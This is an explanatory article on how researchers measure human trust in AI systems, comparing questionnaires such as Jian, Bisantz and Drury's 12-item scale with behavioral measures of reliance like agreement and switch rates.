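# Measuring human trust and reliance on AI: questionnaires versus behavioral measures

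## What trust and reliance mean, and how each is observed

Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) want to know whether people trust an artificial intelligence system about as much as it deserves. People pass on a faulty system's mistakes when they trust it too much, and lose a good system's help when they trust it too little. Researchers measure trust mainly by asking people about it, usually with a questionnaire, or by watching what they do with the system's output. The two methods often give different results, even for the same person and system.

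Suppose an insurance clerk checks 50 answers from an AI system that reads claim forms. Afterwards she rates her trust in the system at 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint. The log records that she accepted 47 of the answers. Under the most widely used definition in this research, her rating is closer to a measure of trust, while the 47 acceptances are evidence of her reliance. Neither number shows whether she was right to accept so many answers, since that depends on how many were correct.

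### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behavior

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people fail to use automatic systems appropriately, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, or who loses nothing if it fails, has no need to trust it. Reliance is the behavior of using a system or acting on its output.

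In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. They put a chain of steps between the two, taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. The clerk may have accepted 47 answers because she had ten minutes for the whole batch, or because she trusts her own reading of the forms even less than the machine's.

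Part of this thinking comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about employees and managers, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In the model, this willingness depends on three perceptions of the other party: ability, which is skill in the relevant domain; benevolence, which is goodwill toward the trusting person apart from any profit; and integrity, which is keeping to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. It also depends on the person's general propensity to trust. If their trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation, they take the risk, for example by handing an important account to a subordinate. The outcome then changes how they perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

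Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust, the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it. An employee who does not trust a colleague may still cooperate with him if a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Her cooperation looks like trust, but it involves little risk. Mayer and colleagues concluded that researchers must measure risk-taking by observing behavior, and trust with a survey or something similar. More monitoring indicates less risk-taking, since a supervisor who checks everything takes little risk. They also held that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what the other party is trusted to do.

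Lee and See class Mayer's definition as an intention, which is closer to behavior than an attitude is. This small theoretical difference affects the wording of a questionnaire. A person can agree with "This system is dependable" and reject "I would let this system decide," or the reverse. Two of Mayer's three factors, benevolence and integrity, also fit machines awkwardly. Lee and See replace the three with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

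### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves trust, and perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of it. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists mostly assess actual trustworthiness, through model performance and governance indicators, while human factors researchers study perceived trustworthiness, and the two groups' results are hard to compare on the same task.

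Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A translator whose trust barely changes when a system's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% shows poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right parts of the system at the right times. The same translator would show low specificity if they trusted the system equally in French and Finnish when it translates only French well.

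Failures in both directions have long histories. Lee and See recall an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for a full day after its automated navigation malfunctioned. In some paper mills, on the other hand, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard names in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and its common cause is false alarms. (They also named a third failing, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard to what this does to the people working with it.)

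False alarms are common partly because the danger is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one item in a thousand is dangerous, about 50 of every 51 alarms are false. Operators who learn to ignore such a detector are responding to their experience of it, but they will eventually ignore a true alarm. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

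When an AI system gives answers one at a time, researchers can apply these ideas to each answer. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, underreliance is rejecting output that is right, and appropriate reliance is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If 10 of the clerk's 50 answers were wrong, she accepted at least seven errors. If exactly three were wrong and she caught all three, her reliance was entirely appropriate, regardless of her answers on the questionnaire.

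Nobody can apply that standard without already knowing the right answers, so a more practical one compares the person with the machine. For alarm systems, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* states that people should do the task themselves if they are better than the system at telling real signals from false ones, and rely on the system if it is better, even if it is imperfect. Calibrated deference applies the same idea to single cases, and means deferring to an AI in exactly those cases where it is more likely to be right than oneself. According to the same paper, most studies of alarm systems find too little deference, and person and machine together often discriminate worse than the machine would alone. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove overreliance, because a clerk who thinks the AI is mediocre but still better than she is does well to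 accept most of its answers.

### Reliance and compliance in research on alarms

Research on alarms uses "reliance" in a narrower sense. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is the tendency to act on an alert. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as no alert comes.

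In the experiment reported in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compliance is the share of bags flagged by the aid that the screener also judged unsafe, and reliance is the share of unflagged bags that the screener also judged safe. Suppose a screener stops 12 of 20 flagged bags and passes 171 of 180 unflagged ones. Compliance is 60% and reliance is 95%. The overall rate of agreement is 91.5%, even though the screener overrules 40% of the aid's alarms. Work on AI usually uses "reliance" in a broader sense that includes both responses.

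### Trust in general, in one system, in one answer

Trust also varies in scope. A disposition to trust is a lasting trait that people have before they encounter the system. Trust in one system changes with experience of it. Trust in one output is a judgment about a particular answer. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, start from Hoff and Bashir's similar division into dispositional, situational and learned trust, and object that researchers often use "situational" and "learned" interchangeably.

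A person's general disposition to trust can differ from their trust in a particular system and from how they use it. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control for the first time, on ten drives over two months. Their trust in the system, measured by questionnaire, rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth, a pattern that a fixed trait could not produce. A trusting disposition also does not necessarily lead to misuse. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

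The clerk's rating applies to the system as a whole, while each acceptance applies to one answer, which she may have compared with the form before agreeing to it. She can therefore have a low opinion of the system and still accept a date that she can see is correct.

### The families of measures

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest inventory of methods. Kohn and colleagues searched three databases, asked specialists for more studies, and sorted about thirty measures into three categories.

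In the 16 self-report measures in their tables, people answer from one to 40 questions about the system or themselves. The nine behavioral measures record what people do: whether they follow a recommendation, delegate a task, take back control, double-check, or stake money on their machine partner in a game. The four physiological measures track gaze, sweating, heart rate, or brain activity.

Kohn and colleagues then asked which part of Mayer's model each measure captures. Questionnaires can measure propensity, perceived trustworthiness and trust, though many combine these into one score. Most behavioral measures capture risk-taking. Kohn and colleagues write that these do not strictly measure trust, because workload and perceived risk also influence behavior, and a busy or poorly trained user can rely on a system while distrusting it. They call the difficulty of inferring the cause of an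 act from the act itself the inverse problem, and they advise researchers to pair behavioral measures with self-report. Questionnaires have a weakness too, since the most common measure of any kind in the reviewed studies was a scale that the studies' researchers had made up themselves, often with a single question.

### Reliability, validity and the size of a correlation

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. One check is internal consistency, or how strongly answers to a scale's items correlate with each other. Another is test-retest reliability, or how well people keep their relative positions when they take the test again. A value of 1 would be perfect on either. Lee and See report that Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, an older questionnaire about trust in other people, has an internal consistency of .76 and a test-retest reliability of .56 over seven months. The lower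 figure may reflect error in the scale, real change in the people, or both.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A measure can give consistent results without being valid, as a bathroom scale would if someone used it to measure height. Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they look for indirect evidence that a measure of it is valid, such as whether scores rise when the system improves. Another form of evidence is convergent validity, which means that the measure correlates with other measures of the same thing.

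A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, which is 4% for a correlation of .2 and 49% for .7. Of 100 people in the upper half on a trust questionnaire, 50 would also be in the upper half on reliance by chance. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, that number rises to about 56 with a correlation of .2 and about 75 with .7. So a correlation of .2 is of little use for predicting what one person will do, and even .7 leaves plenty of exceptions.

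Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are. In the classical formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

so that two measures with reliabilities of .76 and .56 would correlate at only about .65 even if the things behind them were perfectly related. A correlation is also silent about levels. If every clerk in the office gives a low rating and accepts nearly everything, but those with slightly higher ratings accept slightly more, ratings and acceptance can correlate strongly. One clerk with a 3 and 47 acceptances therefore tells us nothing about the correlation.

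When a questionnaire and a behavioral measure correlate weakly, one of them may be poor, or both may be sound but measure different things. The second is to be expected if trust is an attitude and reliance is an act with several causes. Convergent validity is a fair test only for measures of the same thing, and much of the dispute is about whether these two measure the same thing.

### From control rooms to chatbots

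Wong and colleagues date the first study explicitly about trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids. Much of the early work was about operators supervising a machine. Lee and Moray, for example, had people run the controllers of a pasteurization plant with performance bonuses at stake, and relying on the automation meant leaving it in control. With alarms and decision aids, researchers instead observed how people responded to a particular alert or recommendation. Clinical software of that period followed fixed rules, and clinicians overrode many of its medication warnings. Systems that learn from data, and more recently generative AI, are harder to inspect, and a chatbot's user may have to judge each answer separately because the chatbot's competence varies by subject.

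Researchers still disagree about what to measure. Those who follow Lee and See treat trust as a state of mind that behavior reflects imperfectly, so they think researchers have to ask people about it. Others hope to measure the attitude without asking, mainly through brain signals, though Kohn and colleagues considered that work largely exploratory in 2021. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues for moving the focus from trust to behavior, because reliance and compliance are observable and a model can predict them without assumptions about a hidden attitude. The paper concedes that the same behavior can support conflicting interpretations of trust.

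How much that concession matters depends on the purpose. A log and a list of correct answers are enough to count the wrong answers that reach the insurance company's files. But predicting what the clerk would do with twice the time per form requires knowing why she accepted the 47, which the log doesn't record.

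## The case for questionnaires

Defenders of questionnaires, such as Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, argue that studies that record only people's behavior "do not genuinely measure trust." The same paper cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

The case for questionnaires starts from Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. Nobody else can observe a person's attitude, so researchers have to learn about it from what the person reports, whether in a questionnaire, an interview or a running commentary on a task. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but inferring trust from it involves guesswork, because trust is only one of the causes of behavior. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) concludes that an attitude makes a behavior more likely but does not determine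 it.

They illustrate the confusion with two experiments on explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and reported that explanations raised trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm and found no effect on trust, which they measured with a questionnaire. These results may not contradict each other about whether explanations build trust, because the two measures may capture different things.

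The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because trust is a state of mind, it must be known through report. People routinely judge each other's attitudes from conduct, and a report can be wrong, since people may say they trust a system and then act as if they didn't. The argument shows that behavior alone is not enough to establish trust, but not that a questionnaire is enough. The 2022 paper warns against inferring trust from reliance or predicting reliance from trust, and recommends measuring both.

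Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because trust involves accepting that the other party could betray you, and an object cannot betray anyone. Jacovi and colleagues take a middle position, that "trust" is the right word when people attribute intentions to the AI and "reliance" when they don't. If they are right, a trust questionnaire is better suited to users who attribute intentions to a system than to its other users.

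### What behavior leaves out

A questionnaire can detect distrust that a person has no way to act on. Suppose the insurance clerk's employer orders her to accept every answer unless she can document an error within two minutes. Her log would show that she accepted nearly every answer, whether she thought the system was excellent or terrible. Passengers in driverless cars with no steering wheel and people whose loan applications are screened by an algorithm are in a similar position, and in all three cases the only available evidence of trust is what the person says.

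Questionnaires can also separate distrust from ignorance. Scharowski and colleagues describe four states, adapted from work on trust between people. Someone new to a chatbot may have no grounds for trust or distrust. Someone who has seen it write good poems may trust it, and someone who has seen it invent scientific references may distrust it. Someone who has seen both may justifiably trust and distrust it at once. The newcomer and the distrustful user might both decline to use the chatbot, but for reasons that call for different remedies.

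### How Jian, Bisantz and Drury built their scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire has 12 items. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal in 2000, after describing the work in a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Earlier questionnaires reflected their makers' theories of what trust consists of. Jian and colleagues wanted to start instead from how people understand the word, and they borrowed their method from a study of comfort and discomfort in sitting.

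Jian and colleagues first asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to write down what trust and distrust meant to them, and to sort 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri by whether each had to do with trust. After additions and deletions, 96 words remained. Another 120 people then rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust in other people, some for trust in automated systems, and some for trust in general. Jian and colleagues kept 30 words with extreme ratings, 15 positive and 15 negative.

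In the last experiment, 30 people, ten for each kind of trust, rated the similarity of all 435 pairs that those words can form, from "totally different" to "almost the same." Jian and colleagues then used cluster analysis to group the words that people judged to be alike. This produced 12 groups for trust in machines, and they turned each group into a statement. "Deception," "lie," "falsity," "betray," "misleading," "phony" and "cheat" became "The system is deceptive." "Honesty," "promise," "reliability," "trustworthy," "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable."

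People answer each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Items 1 to 5 are negative and items 6 to 12 are positive. To get a single score, researchers reverse the negative answers by subtracting each from 8, and then average all 12:

overall score = [sum of (8 − each negative answer) + sum of positive answers] / 12

Suppose the clerk's rating of 3 came from this scale. She might have answered 4, 3, 5, 6 and 4 on the negative items, which are reverse-scored as 4, 5, 3, 2 and 4 and add up to 18. If her seven positive answers also add up to 18, her score is 36/12, or 3.0. A new colleague who has barely seen the system might answer 1 on every positive item and average 2.2 on the negative ones before reversal. His score would also be 3.0, so the score doesn't distinguish her wariness from his lack of knowledge about the system.

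Participants judged words, but nobody tested the finished statements before publication. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University (2025), which covers scales for research on human-robot interaction, found that the scale met six of their 13 guidelines. It missed some of the others because its makers never defined trust and their article reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity. This was weak initial support for a questionnaire that so many studies have used to measure trust in machines, and most of the evidence in its favor came much later.

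### Other scales, and the disposition to trust

Madsen and Gregor started from theory when they developed their Human-Computer Trust scale in 2000. It has 25 items on five dimensions: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Chancey and colleagues later adapted it to fit Lee and See's division of trust into performance, process and purpose.

Körber's scale combines the models of Mayer and of Lee and See. According to *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), it has six dimensions: reliability and competence, understandability and predictability, the intentions of the developers, propensity to trust, familiarity, and trust itself. Körber treats familiarity as something that affects trust, whereas Jian and colleagues count the item "I am familiar with the system" toward the trust score. The difference matters because someone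 can be familiar with a system and still consider it worthless.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Ullman and Malle developed for robots, separates trust in a machine's performance from moral trust, such as believing that it is sincere. It also lets people mark an item as not applicable to the machine. For generative AI, *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a scale with four factors: affective trust (an emotional bond), competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk.

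Propensity scales measure a person's disposition to trust, so people can fill them in before they encounter any particular system. Frazier and colleagues' four items are about other people ("My tendency to trust others is high"), and Merritt and colleagues' six are about machines ("My tendency to trust machines is high"). McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave both sets to people who then rated particular AI systems on Jian's scale. People more disposed to trust machines usually gave higher ratings, though in one study they did so consistently only when the system performed well. Disposition to trust other people was mostly not significantly related to the ratings. This contrast is informative because the two sets are worded almost identically, so a habit of agreeing with statements about trust should have raised both correlations.

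The number of scales has itself become a problem. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of these questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) complain that constructs and models have proliferated and that validation varies greatly in quality.

### Ratings of good and bad systems

If a scale measures trust in a system, its scores should be higher for a more trustworthy system. McGrath and colleagues tested this for Jian's scale with short written scenarios. In their first study, 270 Americans each read about one of three AI applications: a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or an app for medical diagnosis. For half of them the system performed well, and for the other half it performed badly. The second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity instead of its performance and replaced the medical app with one for booking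 flights.

People gave the better system higher scores every time, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large. For the medical app, the difference was 1.9, which means the average person who read the good version gave a higher score than about 97% of those who read the bad version, if scores follow a bell curve. The scale clearly distinguishes good systems from bad ones across several kinds of AI.

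This was an easy test, however, because a vignette about a system that fails people would lower almost any rating of it, including ratings of its usefulness or of the company behind it. The studies therefore show that the scale is sensitive, but are weaker evidence that it measures trust in particular. The experiment in *To Trust or Distrust AI* provides some evidence that it does, because participants also reported their emotions. After they watched videos of a competent or an incompetent AI, their trust scores for a chatbot fell from 4.57 to 2.00 on the seven-point scale, while their positive emotions fell only from 2.65 to 2.36 on a five-point scale. The trust items evidently measured more than a change of mood. But answers to a single question about risk, which is not a measure of trust, also changed strongly with the same videos.

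McGrath and colleagues then shortened the scale, because 12 questions are too many for a study that needs to ask them repeatedly while people work. They ranked the items on four criteria. Three were about how well an item agreed with the rest of the scale, and the fourth was how well it correlated with people's stated intention to use the system. The three items that ranked highest were about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two new studies, with 182 and 180 people, half the participants answered the short form and half the full scale. Both versions distinguished good systems from bad ones, whether the systems differed in performance or in integrity.

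Three questions can do nearly as well as 12 because random error shrinks quickly as answers are averaged. If every item correlates with every other at r, the reliability of a score made from k items is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If the average correlation between items is .6, one item has a reliability of .60, three have .82 and 12 have .95, so most of the gain comes from the first two extra questions. The main statistical objection to single-item ratings, such as "How much do you trust this system, from 1 to 7?", is that they miss this gain. Researchers also can't check a single rating for internal consistency, and because laboratories word it differently, their results are hard to compare. Researchers still use single items because they take two seconds to answer. Scharowski and colleagues advise against them but used one to ask about risk because they lacked a suitable questionnaire.

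The short form has a cost that its consistency conceals. All three items are positive, so it gives no separate reading of distrust.

### One score or two

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. Across their 96 words, average ratings of closeness to trust and closeness to distrust had a correlation of −.95 for automated systems. That correlation is across words, though, and different people supplied the two sets of ratings. It shows that the words "trust" and "distrust" are opposite in meaning, but one person could still both trust and distrust a system, just as someone can be both generous and selfish.

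Researchers use factor analysis to find out how answers about an actual system group together. A factor is a hidden quantity that would explain why people who score high on certain items also score high on certain others. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the factors in advance and calculate how closely that model reproduces the pattern in the data. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports that Spain and colleagues did this for Jian's scale in 2008 and found evidence for two separate but related factors. Many studies reverse the distrust items and add them to the trust items, which mixes the two factors.

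Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test with AI. They registered their plan in advance and analyzed the answers of 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, one of which behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot stated correctly that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow for a pedestrian. After each video, the participants filled in Jian's scale, with "AI" in place of "system."

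Three statistics describe how well each model fitted the 2,970 sets of answers.

| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (error, allowing for the model's complexity) | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR (average error in the correlations) | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI (improvement over a model with no structure) | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model failed on all three, while the two-factor model passed two and clearly missed the third. This is stronger evidence against a single score than it is evidence that two factors describe the answers well. Scharowski and colleagues judged the two-factor model acceptable. They advise researchers to average items 1 to 5, unreversed, into a distrust score and items 6 to 12 into a trust score, and never to combine the two scores. The clerk would then have a trust score of 2.6 and a distrust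 score of 4.4, and her new colleague would have 1.0 and 2.2.

The trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, much weaker than the −.95 that Jian and colleagues had found for words. Part of that correlation comes from the design, because a bad video lowers trust and raises distrust in nearly everyone who sees it. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of roughly −.5 among people who watched the same video. Positive emotions correlated more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17), and negative emotions more strongly with distrust (.46) than with trust (−.32). Scharowski and colleagues read this pattern as support for an older theory in which trust rests on hope and confidence, and distrust on fear and skepticism.

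Trust and distrust may instead appear as two factors because of how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negative statements and nearly all the trust items are clearly positive ones, and people tend to answer positive and negative statements somewhat differently whatever the topic. Researchers have found spurious factors of this kind in questionnaires about software usability. McGrath and colleagues, whose data also favored two factors, say they cannot rule out this explanation. The pattern of emotions doesn't rule it out either, since a person who readily agrees with positive statements would score higher on both trust and positive emotion.

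Scharowski and colleagues reply that usability researchers had no theoretical reason to expect two factors, whereas trust theorists have argued for them for decades. They add that the structure of a psychological construct is more a theoretical question than a statistical one. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the case for two factors rests mostly on theory, when the factor analysis had appeared to support it. A better test would use both positive and negative statements for each construct, so that researchers could separate the effect of wording from that of meaning. For now, reporting two scores is safer, because readers can combine them later but can't recover them from a published average.

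McGrath and colleagues nonetheless averaged all 12 items in their own studies, citing the scale's high internal consistency (.94 or more). High consistency doesn't imply a single factor, because two groups of items that correlate at −.70 will also produce it once one group is reverse-scored.

### When two trust scales disagree

Jian's scale splits in two and is only weakly related to another trust scale, which makes it harder to say what a "trust score" is. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, reanalyzed earlier experiments in which 129 students performed flight-simulator tasks with the help of an imperfect alarm and completed both Jian's scale and the one that Chancey and colleagues adapted. Both scales had the expected internal structure, with trust and distrust as factors in Jian's, and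 performance, process and purpose in Chancey's. But Jian's trust items predicted the three factors of the other scale only to a small or moderate extent, and the distrust items predicted none of them.

The choice of scale could change a study's conclusion. In one experiment, students who handled three tasks at once gave higher ratings on Jian's scale than students who handled two, while ratings on Chancey's scale were about the same in both groups.

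Defenders of questionnaires can attribute a mismatch with behavior to workload or to a lack of choice, but this disagreement between the two scales is harder to explain, because the same students were describing the same alarm. Yamani and colleagues suggest that researchers might use the two scales to capture different characteristics of trust. That is sensible advice, but it means that a study hasn't fully described its method if it reports only that people were asked whether they trusted the system.

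Some trust scales do agree with each other. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a ten-item questionnaire about a particular piece of health advice and gave it to 385 people in the United Kingdom. Its trust items correlated at .67 with Jian's scale. Yamani and colleagues collected their data using a simple alarm in a laboratory, and their result may not apply to every pair of scales or every kind of machine.

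Kopka and colleagues also object that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness, not trust. In Jian's scale, for example, seven of the 12 items describe the system ("The system is dependable"), and only five describe the respondent ("I am wary of the system"). The new scale instead has statements such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice." It was somewhat more closely related than Jian's to whether people took the advice, though the margins of error overlap. People also answered it just after deciding, so they may partly have been describing what they had just done.

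### Stated trust and stated intentions

Another argument for Jian's scale, from McGrath and colleagues, is that it predicts what people intend to do. In their vignette studies, participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." In the integrity study, age, gender, education, general dispositions to trust and the version of the vignette together explained 30% to 55% of the variation in these intentions. Adding the trust score raised the figure above 70% for every application.

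Both measures, however, are seven-point ratings that the same person gave within minutes of each other, about a hypothetical system described in a paragraph of text. Anyone who has just agreed that "I can trust the system" will feel some pressure to agree that she would follow it. McGrath and colleagues chose the short form's items partly because they correlated with stated intentions, so the form's success in predicting those intentions in new samples is less impressive.

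*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* has the same weakness. Trust scores correlated at .59 with how important participants said generative AI was to them and at .44 with how often they said they used it. The paper presents these correlations as evidence of the scale's "predictive utility for actual engagement patterns," but frequency of use was also self-reported.

A partial defense is that a trust scale should first predict intention, which comes directly after attitude in Lee and See's chain from belief to behavior. A good scale might still predict behavior poorly, because a deadline or a supervisor can prevent people from acting as they intended. But ratings of trust and intention could agree because both are ratings. McGrath and colleagues concede this limitation and call for studies that measure actual behavior.

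### Reworded items and deceptive chatbots

Jian and colleagues wrote their items for automated systems in general, and researchers routinely alter them. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, for example by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable." Even a change this small could affect the answers, because people judge the same technology differently depending on whether it is called a computer program, an algorithm or AI. Few researchers check whether the altered scale still works.

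Such a check is not especially difficult. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an experiment that used another trust questionnaire, an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues, with the AI's name inserted into each statement. A new factor analysis found that benevolence and integrity, two of Mayer's three factors, correlated at .97, too closely to tell apart. Participants do not seem to have distinguished between whether the AI meant well and whether it was principled. The researchers therefore merged the two factors and kept competence separate.

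Keeping the original wording is also risky, because its meaning can change as the machines change. "The system is deceptive" is close to a figure of speech when it describes an autopilot or an alarm. People can take it literally about a chatbot, which produces sentences, some of them false and persuasive. One respondent may think the item asks whether the chatbot intends to mislead, another whether its answers are often wrong, and a third what the company's motives are. Kopka and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully answer the item "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" about AI health advice, since patients see nothing of the developer, the data or the algorithm.

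The video experiment gives some grounds for this worry. The chatbot that said 50 is bigger than 5,000 received an average distrust score of 4.81, almost as high as the 4.95 for the car that seemed about to hit a pedestrian. Yet participants rated the car's video as far riskier (89 versus 46 out of 100). Many of them probably used words about deceit to report incompetence, though they may have suspected the chatbot of bad faith.

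Scharowski and colleagues found no major statistical problem with any of the 12 items. The five distrust items all had substantial loadings (correlations between an item and its factor), from .68 for the item about underhandedness to .82. But a high loading shows only that answers to one item rise and fall with answers to the others. If everyone read "deceptive" as "inaccurate," the loadings could be just as high. Körber's scale deals with this ambiguity more directly by asking separately about the developers' intentions, and Ullman and Malle's does so by letting respondents say that an item does not fit.

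Jian's scale may also bias people's answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined this possibility in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, and Kopka and colleagues list a tendency toward overly positive answers among the scale's limitations. A constant bias would do little harm to a comparison between two systems, but it would matter a good deal to someone who wants to know whether a score of 5 means that people trust a system too much.

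In 1998, Jian and colleagues proposed testing their questionnaire by letting a system's performance deteriorate while people used it, and checking whether the ratings fell as people stopped relying on it. The vignettes and videos used in 2025 could not provide that test, because the participants had no system to use.

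## The case for measuring advice-taking

Other researchers give people a system to use and record whether they act on its output. They argue that an AI system does good or harm mainly through what people do with its output. If the insurance clerk accepts a wrong answer, it goes into the company's files, whatever she thinks of the system.

These researchers also doubt that people report their trust accurately. Nass and Moon described how people are polite even to computers, so users may flatter a system that asks them to rate it. People may also mispredict their own behavior, sincerely endorsing an adviser and then ignoring the advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite evidence that people follow their intuitions even when they recognize that another judgment is more likely to be correct.

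Another advantage of measuring advice-taking is that software can record choices as people make them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, consider questionnaires too intrusive for real work. In their experiment, 116 people inspected a road for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint they either let the drone inspect the road or looked at the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather, when people could do better on their own. If someone chose the drone at a checkpoint in bad weather, and had also done so at one of the two checkpoints before it, the software showed or played a warning. People who got no warnings kept choosing the drone in bad weather, although a gauge on the screen always showed its current reliability. The warnings changed people's choices significantly.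 Using a questionnaire to decide when to warn people would have meant stopping the task at every checkpoint.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most research on advice-taking uses the judge-advisor experiment, a design that Logg and colleagues credit to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). The judge makes the decision, and the advisor offers an opinion but has no vote. The advisor may be another person or a computer program, or the judge may just see a number on a screen. In the usual two-step procedure, the judge answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

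Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. For the opening of the Suez Canal, a student might answer 1905. The students then went through the whole list again and gave final estimates, this time seeing their own first estimate and another student's, say 1830, beside each question. They earned about 30 cents for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, so they had some reason to use the advice well. In this example, averaging the two estimates would have helped, since it gives 1867.5 and the canal opened in 1869.

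The first answer gives researchers a baseline. Without it, they can't tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the advisor was persuaded or already agreed.

### Agreement, switching and delegation

When the possible answers are categories, such as "pay" and "refuse," the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed to its answer. The two rates can give opposite impressions. Suppose the clerk and a colleague each judge 50 claims in two steps.

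| | First answer matched the AI's | Differed, then switched | Differed, did not switch | Agreement rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 45 | 0 | 5 | 90% | 0% |
| Colleague | 20 | 25 | 5 | 90% | 83% |

The clerk never yielded to the AI when they disagreed, and her colleague usually did, yet their agreement rates are identical. People will sometimes agree with an AI even if they ignore its advice. If there are two possible answers, and a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they will agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when both are wrong). An agreement rate of 70% would then be no evidence of reliance.

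The switch rate avoids this problem but uses less of the data. The clerk's rate of zero is based on only five cases. It excludes the cases in which the AI agreed with her, even if that agreement stopped her from checking further. She may also have been right to keep her answer all five times, which is why some researchers score reliance against correct answers.

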